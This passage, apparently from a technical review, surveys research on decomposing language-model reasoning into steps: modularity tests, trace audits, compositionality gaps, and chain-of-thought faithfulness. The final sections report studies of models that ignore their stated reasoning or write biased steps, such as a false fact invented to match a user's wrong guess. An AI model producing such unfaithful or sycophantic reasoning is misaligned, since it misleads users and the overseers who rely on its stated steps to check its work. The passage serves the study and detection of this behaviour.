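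If the step is modular, its new outputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the regenerated traces should also come from the same distribution as the original traces. Cohen and Cohen compare the two groups of traces by their share of correct answers, number of steps, and distribution of step sequences. For the sequences, they calculate how far apart the two distributions are, then shuffle the traces between the groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large.

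Cutting a trace and asking the model to continue could itself change what it writes. So when a step appeared non-modular, the researchers ran a control that cut the trace at the same place but kept the original output. If the control also changed the later steps, they counted the result as unclear.

In the language tasks, they tested about 25 steps and found clear evidence against two, both from a task about identifying errors in translations. One more was unclear. The results were worse in the algorithmic tasks, where one of the seven reported steps was non-modular, one was probably non-modular and three were unclear. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed all of these steps.

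The paper concludes that non-modular steps are rare in language tasks. Its tests could probably detect only large effects, since they used about thirty problems per task and a strict correction for the number of tests. As Cohen and Cohen acknowledge, the method can show that a step isn't modular, but not that it is.

There is also evidence that the surrounding text helps the model perform a step even when the step's inputs should be enough. For 16 steps whose outputs a Python function could check, accuracy was 97.5% inside a trace and 91.0% in isolation. Accuracy on one step, which rewrites part of an arithmetic expression, fell from 93.3% in a trace to 73.3% in isolation. Perhaps the model does better in a full trace because the earlier calls serve as extra examples.

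### Auditing the sequence of steps

If a trace names its steps, a short program can check whether the model followed a procedure. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to medical calculations. The model reads a patient's notes and a set of scoring rules, extracts the measurement each rule needs, applies the rule and adds up the points. If the model skips a rule that would have added no points, the total can still be right, but the program can detect the omission because the trace will have fewer rule-evaluation steps than rules in the model's list.

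They trained a model with seven billion parameters to write in this format without example traces in the prompt. It first imitated traces written by Claude models, then learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the format. They wrote the checks by hand after studying training examples. These are three of the checks for the scoring-rule problems:

| Check | Traces that fail | Accuracy when failing | Accuracy when passing |
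| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One data-extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| One evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Points added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |

A failed check is a warning sign, but it may not be the cause of the wrong answer. For example, complicated patient records could make the model both skip steps and misread values. A failed check can also be harmless. On problems that use a formula instead of rules, 49% of traces failed an exact arithmetic check but were as accurate as the others. The benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, so small rounding differences don't matter.

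Checks of this kind mostly find non-local errors. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass them and still carry out individual steps incorrectly. In one of their comparisons, a different model of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed each structural check on fewer than 5% of the scoring-rule problems but answered only 31.1% correctly. It usually followed the procedure and made its mistakes within the steps. If most errors are local, as they were on BIG-Bench Hard, counting steps will miss most of them.

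Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no hand-written checks. They fitted simple statistical models to the sequences of step names and flagged traces with unusual sequences. With one of these models, accuracy on the formula problems was 72% for the least typical third of traces and 97% for the most typical third. The method relies on the usual sequence being a good one. On the scoring rules, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly got wrong, its typical traces were if anything less accurate (32% compared with 46%, a difference that could be due to chance).

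### Keeping the steps apart

The modularity test checks whether a model used only a step's inputs. Running each step in a separate call, as in factored decomposition, enforces this restriction. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses "pseudo-tools" for this purpose. Each pseudo-tool has a name, typed inputs and a description, much like a stub in Program Trace Prompting, but using it starts a new model call that receives only those inputs.

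A step that runs as a separate call can also be replaced with ordinary code. Kumar and colleagues had a strong coding model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to write Python functions that reproduced the pseudo-tools' outputs. It succeeded for 12 pseudo-tools across 7 of the 13 benchmarks. A person can read these functions, and they always give the same output for the same input.

The separation disappears if an optimiser can rewrite the whole procedure. Kumar and colleagues also let coding models write the program that calls the pseudo-tools. On three tasks, the resulting programs bypassed the pseudo-tools and found the answer by text matching and search, sometimes in hundreds of steps. Most of these programs worked well on new problems, but they no longer produced the partial results the designers had planned to inspect. As with leakage in bottleneck models, the optimisation did not reward using the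 named steps.

Lei and colleagues tested how much the separation itself affects performance. They collected successful traces, had a model identify the recurring operations, and turned these into written procedures. The model then either read a procedure in its main context or called the same text as a subroutine, which ran in a separate call without access to the earlier work. Averaged over five tasks, separate calls raised the share of correct answers by 15.6 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 11.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

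This result comes from a different comparison than the finding that steps are less accurate in isolation, so the two may not conflict. Cohen and Cohen gave an isolated step only its own small inputs. Lei and colleagues gave each subroutine the complete problem, along with a phrase saying what to focus on. In a murder mystery, for example, the subroutine for judging a suspect received the entire story and lacked only what the model had already written.

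Modularity is easier to satisfy but less informative when the whole problem is declared as an input to a step. For the task of planning a day of meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a library with a single subroutine, which generates the entire schedule. That step is modular by construction, but it produces no intermediate results to inspect before the answer. A useful step therefore needs inputs that are narrow as well as complete.

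### Adding the structure afterwards

All these methods constrain the model while it reasons. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model reason freely, then converts its chain of thought into steps of four types: computing a value, using a fact from the problem, making a deduction and drawing the conclusion. Each step lists the facts and earlier claims it depends on. A program checks the arithmetic and confirms that no step relies on a later one. A language model judges the deductions, which code can't check.

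The translator may hide the errors that the check is meant to find. If a robot's route crosses a forbidden square, a model that has read the route might omit the rule against this from its translation. Zhong and colleagues therefore have one model call extract the facts and constraints from the problem alone, before a second call translates the reasoning. This protects the constraints, but the second call could still repair or distort a step.

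Listing a step's evidence doesn't prove that the evidence supports it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model cites passages for each claim and the researchers then black out those passages. Let $p_1$ be a verifier's probability that the claim follows from the full text, $p_0$ its probability after the redaction, and $o$ the confidence that the model stated. The test compares two distances:

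$$\text{required} = \mathrm{KL}(o \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \text{observed} = \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0),$$

where KL measures, in bits, how far apart two yes-or-no probabilities are. Suppose the model claims 95% confidence, and the verifier gives the claim 90% with the passages and 85% without them. The stated confidence requires about 0.07 bits of support, but the passages supply only about 0.02, so the test flags the step.

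The redaction test removes the passages a step cites to check whether the claim needs them. It complements the modularity test, which checks whether a step's declared inputs are enough by removing everything else. Redaction measures how well the passages support the claim in a verifier's judgment, but it doesn't establish which passages the model used when it wrote the claim.

### Reasoning models

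Developers now train many language models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) gives three reasons why these chains are hard to audit: many tasks have no standard procedure, models can word the same step in many ways, and the number of possible solutions is often too large for anyone to say which steps are best. The paper avoids these difficulties by using well-defined computational tasks and specifying how a model must write each elementary step.

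Other researchers label the steps afterwards. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) reviews several such schemes. One divides DeepSeek-R1's traces into a problem definition, a decomposition, and repeated cycles of reconstruction before the answer. Labels like these describe the kind of work a passage does, but they don't record its inputs and outputs, which a checker would need to know.

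The definitions of local errors, non-local errors and modular steps apply to any model that writes steps with inputs and outputs. The measured rates are harder to generalize because they come from one 2024 model on tasks that are now old. The lesson of the removed input probably matters more for reasoning models. A model that works out the answer in a long private chain and then writes a tidy trace can consult that chain at every step, so the trace may describe work that is already finished. *Cognitive BASIC* (2025) proposes having the model interpret a line-numbered program and record its memory after every instruction. This gives a reader more to inspect, but the model still carries out every instruction itself and could draw on other text in its context.

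Training a model to reason directly in the structured format avoids the separate private chain. Leng and colleagues trained a small reasoning model this way, and its results suggest that the format does little harm to accuracy. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it scored 75.2%, compared with 77.0% for a model that received the same training with free-form reasoning. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94.0%, but most of that gap must come from the training, since the free-form model was almost as far behind. The order was reversed on the medical scoring rules, where the structured model scored 43.2%, the free-form model scored 38.4%, and the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which had not been trained on those problems, scored 14.2%.

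## Does splitting a task make the answers more accurate?

Splitting a task doesn't always make the answers more accurate, though it does make errors easier to find. A split helps if the model can do each part but fails to combine the parts unaided. It can also reduce accuracy, because every added step is another chance to make a mistake.

### Knowing the parts but missing the whole

A model may know all three facts behind the *Metropolis* question and still answer "Germany". Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. It is the probability of a wrong answer when the model answers every subquestion correctly:

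$$\text{gap} = P(\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{all subquestions right}).$$

Press and colleagues measured the gap of about 40% in GPT-3 models, using two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. They narrowed it with a prompt called self-ask, which has the model write and answer follow-up questions one at a time until it can answer the original question.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models. In one task, the model had to give the birth year of a book's author from the book's title, after seeing ten other titles with the correct years. Separate prompts tested whether it could name the author from the title and give the birth year from the author's name. The table pools four such tasks.

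| Model | Compositionality gap |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |

The gap shrinks as models get larger, but with diminishing returns. For Llama 3, it didn't shrink at all between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) before answering, have smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. o4-mini improves most, but it is proprietary, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

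These models are no longer current, but small models still show the gap clearly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 two-step chains. The models answered nearly all the individual steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Their wrong answers were typically the intermediate result, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

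Some of the measured gap may come from unstable recall rather than a failure to combine facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model can answer a subquestion correctly once without recalling the fact reliably. But unstable recall can't explain the whole gap. Among the 7 to 13 billion parameter models it tested, two training methods could differ by less than two percentage points in stability of recall and by over 40 points in the remaining failures to combine facts.

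In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the network's internal workings. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on invented facts. The training data included every fact by itself but only some of the facts in two-step questions. The networks learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as a second step in training. Otherwise their accuracy stayed near chance, even though they had learned both facts.

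A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. In these networks, the lower layers looked up the first fact, and the upper layers had to use the result to look up the second. But when the network learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers looked it up and the upper layers only turned the result into a word, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by running the data through the same layers twice. If large models work similarly, this would explain why writing down the intermediate result helps. Once Fritz Lang's birthplace is in the text, the next lookup can start from the bottom layer again. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites compatible evidence that larger models are better at the first step but hardly any better at the second.

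Some early prompting experiments found very large gains from decomposition. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Least-to-most prompting reached 99.7% accuracy with 14 examples, compared with 16% for chain of thought. SCAN commands divide cleanly into shorter commands, but most real questions can't be divided so cleanly.

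### Tasks that need intermediate results for training

Partial results can also determine whether a model learns a task at all. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, using a task where the model must determine whether half of the positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The model isn't told which half to count.

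With 32 bits, there are about 601 million ways to choose the 16 that matter. A learner that has found 15 of them still does no better than guessing, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. Training on answers alone therefore gives almost no indication of progress.

Wies and colleagues added intermediate labels to the training data. The first labels each record whether a pair of relevant bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Later labels do the same for groups of four, then eight, and finally the full set. Each label now depends on only two earlier values, and each of the first labels has only 496 possible pairs of bits behind it.

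They proved that with these labels, even a simple network can reach any desired accuracy, with an amount of training that grows polynomially with the length of the string. Without the labels, standard gradient descent, the usual training method, needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the length to do noticeably better than guessing. Errors in the intermediate results accumulate, but the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured with correct inputs. With 32 bits there are 15 results including the answer, so if each is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

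The proof concerns an older type of network, so Wies and colleagues also trained transformers on the puzzle. A transformer trained with intermediate labels easily learned the 32-bit version, while one trained without them had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

The positive result extends to any task that a computer can solve efficiently, because every such computation divides into small logical operations. However, training requires the correct result of each operation, which people can rarely supply for questions in ordinary language. Wies and colleagues also do not establish which practical tasks need these intermediate results.

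Later work suggests that a model can sometimes learn the finer steps without examples of them. In *Zipping the Thought* (2026), models learned to apply a chain of functions from examples that always combined two functions in one line. A chain of five functions doesn't divide into pairs, so the model had to apply a single function on its own line, which no example had shown. Models trained only to imitate the examples couldn't do this until they went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. However, they could already write coarse steps before reinforcement learning, whereas a network starting on the bit puzzle can't.

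### When training on answers is enough

Results are less favourable for ordinary reading comprehension. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (Wei, Lawrie and colleagues, 2023) used HotpotQA and DROP, two sets of multi-step questions that come with the text needed to answer them. For example, the question of who co-founded View Askew Productions and produced numerous films starring Jason Lee is split into three subquestions: who founded the company, who produced Lee's films, and who belongs to both groups. People had written the subquestions in advance, so the models didn't have to plan the steps.

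Wei and colleagues trained five models with and without these decompositions. In the explicit version, the model answers the subquestions in order and copies each answer into later subquestions. In another version, it receives the original question preceded by tags for the types of reasoning required, such as "select" and "intersection". The table shows the share of the two largest models' HotpotQA answers that exactly matched the reference.

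| What the model receives | Alpaca-7B | LLaMA-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original question only | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| Subquestions, one at a time | 54.8% | 53.4% |
| Subquestions with all earlier steps and answers | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Original question with reasoning tags | 57.0% | 60.9% |

LLaMA's small gain from the tags is within the variation between training runs. Across all the models and both datasets, no form of decomposition clearly outperformed training on the original questions.

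Decomposition did help when training examples were scarce. Wei and colleagues compared a model that answered subquestions without any HotpotQA training with models trained end-to-end on different numbers of HotpotQA examples. The end-to-end model became more accurate than the decomposed one at between 100 and 250 examples for UnifiedQA-v2, which was already trained on other question sets, and at between 250 and 1,000 for T5.

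Of 50 errors examined from the untrained model that used subquestions, 21 (42%) were due to problems with the reference annotation. For example, it might list "Kevin Elliot Pollak" but not "Kevin Pollak". Of the remaining 29 errors, 20 began in an earlier subquestion and carried through to the answer.

HotpotQA and DROP have no reference answers for the subquestions, so training in the explicit version corrected only the last step. The models decomposed the task without the intermediate supervision that the proof by Wies and colleagues requires, so this result doesn't contradict the proof. Wei and colleagues also note that decomposition consistently helps when a system has to search for its documents, because the system can retrieve a different fact for each subquestion.

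### How extra steps can make an answer worse

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. If $e_k$ is the difference between the model's belief and the right answer after step $k$, then

$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} + \gamma_k\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $\alpha_k$, between −1 and 1, measures how well the subtask addresses what is still wrong. The noise in solving it is $\varepsilon_k$, and $\gamma_k$, between 0 and 1, is how far the model moves its belief in response. (The paper puts a minus sign before the noise, which makes no difference because the noise is symmetric.) Let $r_k = 1-\gamma_k\bar\alpha$ be the share of the error that step $k$ leaves in place when its subtask has the average quality $\bar\alpha$. After $N$ steps, the expected squared error is

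$$\mathcal E(N) = b_0\,(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_N)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\gamma_k\, r_{k+1}\cdots r_N\big)^2 + \Delta(N).$$

The first term is what remains of the initial squared error $b_0$. The second is accumulated noise, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon_k$, and $\Delta(N)$ is the extra error from variation in subtask quality.

Suppose the squared error starts at 1, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.16$ throughout, and the first three subtasks each have $\alpha = 0.8$. The squared error falls to 0.40 after the first subtask, 0.18 after the second and 0.11 after the third. If the fourth is misleading, with $\alpha = -0.4$, the squared error rises to 0.19, which cancels the improvement from the third.

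Under the equation, adding steps can raise the expected error only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, perhaps because the model has run out of useful subtasks. If every subtask in the example is equally good, the error keeps falling towards a floor of about 0.06. Jin and colleagues say that the error always falls to a minimum at some number of steps and then rises, so a model can lose accuracy by stopping too late, but the equation doesn't guarantee that rise.

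*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that reasoning models took more steps than necessary on 60% to 70% of questions that gave no clear sign of when to stop, but on fewer than 20% of questions with a fixed chain of facts. In experiments on synthetic tasks, *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) found that a moderate amount of redundant reasoning helped most.

To test their account, Jin and colleagues had eight models infer hidden rules from records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games. Some rules were standard and others were unusual, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90% of the standard rules. On one of the unusual chess rules, the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

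The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from reasoning. The test used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and two of the other three reasoning models were also small. Comparing OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4o is fairer, but GPT-4o also judged whether each inferred rule was correct.

The breakdown of errors is more informative. Annotators sorted the failures of three reasoning models by type:

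| Type of error | Share of failures, by model and game |
| --- | --- |
| Badly chosen subtask | 3% to 14% |
| Error in solving a subtask | 79% to 95% |
| Stopping too early or too late | 1% to 8% |

The most common solving error, which accounted for 40% to 61% of failures, was applying arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers. So most failures occurred inside the steps, as in Cohen and Cohen's traces.

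Jin and colleagues tried one fix for each type of error. They gave the model a template for identifying the relevant objects, proposing rules and checking them on new cases. They also added worked examples that solved subtasks without unnecessary arithmetic, and set a limit of 1,000 tokens to discourage long chains. Using all three fixes raised accuracy on the first three unusual rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and usually worked better than any single fix. Either the template or the examples helped most, depending on the game, while the token limit brought moderate gains. Because the template is an imposed decomposition, the experiment shows that free-form reasoning can lower accuracy and that a suitable structure can recover some of the loss.

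### Named subtasks or paraphrased questions?

Asking a model several subquestions takes more calls than asking one question, and the extra calls alone could explain a gain in accuracy. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) compares two methods for yes-or-no classification. In one, the model answered ten named subquestions about each case, such as whether two sentences share many words. In the other, it answered ten paraphrases of the original question. In both, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) learned how to weight the ten scores.

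They tested 25 combinations of model and dataset, using a measure of how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, where 1 is perfect. The paraphrases ranked better in 20 combinations and the subquestions in four, with one tie. The average scores were:

| Dataset | Named subquestions | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ (general questions) | 0.857 | 0.928 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.912 | 0.945 |
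| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 0.835 | 0.890 |

Neither subquestions nor paraphrases reliably improved on asking once for an answer and a confidence level. Subquestions did better than the single call in only four combinations and paraphrases in nine, at ten times the cost. The gains were mostly in weaker models. In some cases subquestions did much worse. With GPT-4.1-mini on PubMedQA, they lowered the score from 0.953 to 0.667. Paraphrases scored 0.960 there, so the choice of subquestions caused the drop, not the repeated calls.

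The advantage of the subquestions over ten paraphrases is that a person can see which subquestion produced an error. In one MNLI example, GPT-4o-mini gave a high score to the subquestion about whether the second sentence follows from the first, and the statistical model relied heavily on that score and reached the wrong answer. This attribution is imperfect, though. When Sun and colleagues refitted the weights on different samples, only five to seven of the ten kept the same sign throughout, so a subquestion can count for "yes" in one fit and "no" in another.

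### Does a split help models that already reason at length?

Reasoning models write intermediate steps without being told to, so an imposed plan has less to add. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared two systems under equal limits on reasoning tokens. In one, the model reasoned through the whole question in a single pass. In the other, a planner divided the question into ordered steps, separate calls worked through them and passed their results forward, and a final call wrote the answer. The step calls together had the same token limit as the single pass.

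The experiments tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on two sets of questions that combine several facts. The table shows averages over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Token limit | Single pass | Planned steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
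| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% |

Planned steps are more accurate than a single pass only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either system to reason usefully. About half of that advantage comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro on one dataset, and Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's token limits don't work as stated. At 1,000 tokens or more, the single pass is three to four points more accurate on average, although the difference is small for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

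These limits were maximums, so the systems didn't necessarily use equal amounts of computation. Taking actual use into account seems to favour the single pass even more. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly twice as many visible reasoning tokens with planned steps as in a single pass, but answered 28.7% of questions correctly, compared with 33.1% for the single pass. On questions that only the single pass got right, the planned version tended to consider more people and places and lose track of the question's conditions.

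Tran and Kiela explain the result with an inequality from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ the full context available to the single pass and $M$ the messages passed between steps. Since the system produces $M$ from $C$,

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

which means that the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. This is true, but it applies to an ideal reader. A chain of thought adds no information to the question either, yet it often helps, because the model has limited capacity to work with the information it has. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the inequality.

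Planned steps became competitive when the single pass had trouble using its context. Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B with part of the text replaced by random tokens. The single pass was still ahead with 30% replaced, but planned steps were clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put planned steps ahead.

Lei and colleagues may have seen large gains from separate calls because their subroutines followed procedures taken from successful solutions to similar problems, whereas Tran and Kiela's planner had to devise a new plan for each question. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) suggests that planning can be a weak point. Reasoning models carried out subtasks better than ordinary models at every size tested, but at 14 billion parameters they wrote more invalid plans.

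### Where a gain is likely

Splitting a task can improve accuracy when its steps depend on each other and the model would otherwise answer immediately. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on the most strictly sequential tasks, a model that answers immediately can do no better than guessing, whatever its training. Adding meaningless filler tokens doesn't help. On other tasks, a model can learn to answer directly without losing accuracy. Most reasoning models already write the steps they need, so this benefit applies mainly when cost or speed rules out long reasoning.

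Very long tasks with known steps are another good candidate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, while models that write out the whole solution start to fail beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate calls that saw only what they needed for it, and sampled answers until one was $k$ votes ahead. If each call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing answer, the vote is right with probability

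$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each call is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes at each step gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%. The system solved a task of over a million steps without a mistake, using relatively small non-reasoning models. Voting on complete solutions would be useless, because almost none would be correct. The method requires someone to define the steps in advance, and a correct answer to each step has to be more likely than any wrong one. It also uses several calls per step, so the result does not show that splitting a task improves accuracy at equal compute.

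Separating unrelated tasks may also help. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that when one prompt contains several tasks, models reduce their reasoning on each by roughly the same proportion. This does the most harm to tasks that need long reasoning, because less of their reasoning is unnecessary. Separate prompts should avoid this, though they would normally use more tokens in total. Splitting can also reduce token use. In a single example from *D-CORE* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 1,616 reasoning tokens on an undivided request and 799 after a split into three subtasks, which it solved correctly.

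Splitting a task is most likely to improve accuracy when training examples are scarce, when documents can be retrieved separately for each subquestion, or when the training data include correct intermediate results. Tests on 2025 models give little reason to expect that imposing a plan will make a reasoning model more accurate on a short question with clean input. Someone who wants to locate errors may still prefer to use a plan, even if it lowers accuracy by a few points.

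## Do the stated steps show how the model reached its answer?

Locating the first error in a trace explains a wrong answer only if the model used the trace to reach that answer. Stated steps can mislead in two ways. The model may ignore them, for example because its answer was already fixed before it wrote any, or it may use steps that were shaped by something left out of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call these failures ignored reasoning and biased reasoning.

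Suppose a user asks the *Metropolis* question and adds that they think the answer is Germany. If the model writes that Fritz Lang was born in Vienna and then answers "Germany", it has ignored its own steps, and a reader can see that something is wrong. If it instead writes that he was born in Berlin to support the user's guess, the trace looks coherent. A reader can find the false birthplace but will probably assume the model didn't know the correct one.

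### Three tests

Researchers have no record of the model's actual reasoning to compare with the stated steps, so they change the steps or the question and observe what happens to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used two such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to check whether a model ignored its stated reasoning.

One test cuts the reasoning short:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and answers the question.
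2. The researchers delete the chain of thought, then restore it one sentence at a time.
3. At each point, the model has to answer from the part it has.
4. The researchers record how often this answer matches the original one.

If the model gives the same answer after one sentence, or none, it probably didn't need the rest.

The other test inserts a mistake. In one example, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. A second model then changed the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, and the original model continued from that point. It calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer changed, so it depended at least partly on the stated steps.

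Lanham and colleagues applied both tests to a 175-billion-parameter model. The scores below are averages over the places where they cut or altered the reasoning. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and a score of 1 means it always did.

| Task | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
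| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the school science questions, the model's answer was nearly always set before it wrote any reasoning. On the logic questions, its answers depended on the reasoning even though the reasoning barely improved accuracy. Lanham and colleagues point out that a low score for this dependence doesn't prove unfaithfulness, since the written steps can still correctly describe the reasons for an answer that was set beforehand. A high score rules out only one kind of unfaithfulness.

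In a further test, replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from extra computation. In another, rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on information encoded in the exact wording.

The test for biased reasoning comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023). Researchers add something to the context that points towards a wrong answer, then check whether accuracy falls and whether the model mentions the addition in its reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used two versions. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the correct answer to every example in the prompt is "A", and the researchers score the model only on questions where "A" is wrong.

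### The same question under two decompositions

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used these tests to compare chain of thought with the two forms of decomposition. One example in their prompts is a multiple-choice question about the maiden name of the NBA career scoring leader's wife. The options are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

Factored decomposition has three stages:

1. **Decompose.** The model reads the question and writes three subquestions: which player has the record, who that player's wife is, and what her maiden name is. The later subquestions contain placeholders for the earlier answers.
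2. **Answer in fresh contexts.** A separate call receives only the subquestion about the record and returns "LeBron James". The model puts this name into the next subquestion, and another fresh call returns "Savannah James". A third call returns "Brinson".
3. **Recompose.** A final call receives the original question, the options, and the subquestions with their answers. It chooses Brinson.

In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes the same subquestions and answers in one continuous text, with the original question and options in its context throughout. It then chooses an option.

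Suppose the user suggests "Alcindor", the birth name of Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, the previous record holder. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model has read the suggestion before it says who holds the record. In factored decomposition, the model answers this subquestion in a separate call that doesn't include the suggestion. The suggestion can still influence which subquestions the model writes and which final option it chooses, because the original question, including the suggestion, is in the prompt at both stages.

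### What the comparison found

The test set had 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. Two of them (HotpotQA and StrategyQA) suit step-by-step reasoning, while the others cover elementary science and common misconceptions. The prompts for all the methods in the table included worked examples.

| | End-to-end | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
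| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change, user suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change, examples always "A" | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Average accuracy change under bias | −10.5 | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

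(The end-to-end average is the paper's own figure, although its two components average −11.9.)

Chain-of-thought decomposition is about as accurate as chain of thought, and the 0.4-point difference is well within sampling error. Factored decomposition is 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought and keeps only a third of chain of thought's improvement over end-to-end prediction.

When someone inserts a mistake into the steps, the answer changes much more often with either form of decomposition than with plain chain of thought. But when the prompt is biased toward an answer, chain-of-thought decomposition does worse than plain chain of thought, and worse than no reasoning at all. Nearly all of that difference comes from the test in which the prompt suggests an answer. On the "always A" test, the three reasoning methods perform almost the same, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute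 factored decomposition's small gain to noise.

They also rescale the measures and average them into one faithfulness score. Chain-of-thought decomposition scores higher than chain of thought, but giving the bias tests enough weight would reverse the order. The separate results are more useful because the tests measure different things. Inserting a mistake tests whether the steps affect the answer, while adding a bias tests whether something unmentioned affects the steps or the answer. Chain-of-thought decomposition seems to make the answer depend more on the steps while still letting anything in the context influence them. For example, the trace that places Lang's birth in Berlin would pass the inserted-mistake test, because changing "Berlin" to "Lisbon" would change the answer, but the trace still wouldn't show the user's influence.

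### Does dependence on the steps mean faithfulness?

Part of the extra dependence may come from the instructions. In factored decomposition, the final call's prompt describes the subanswers as definitely correct and tells the model to defer to them entirely, so a model that obeys will follow an inserted mistake. But chain-of-thought decomposition had no such instruction and still scored 28.7%, so the instruction can explain only a small part of the gap between decomposition and chain of thought. It might explain the five-point difference between the two forms of decomposition.

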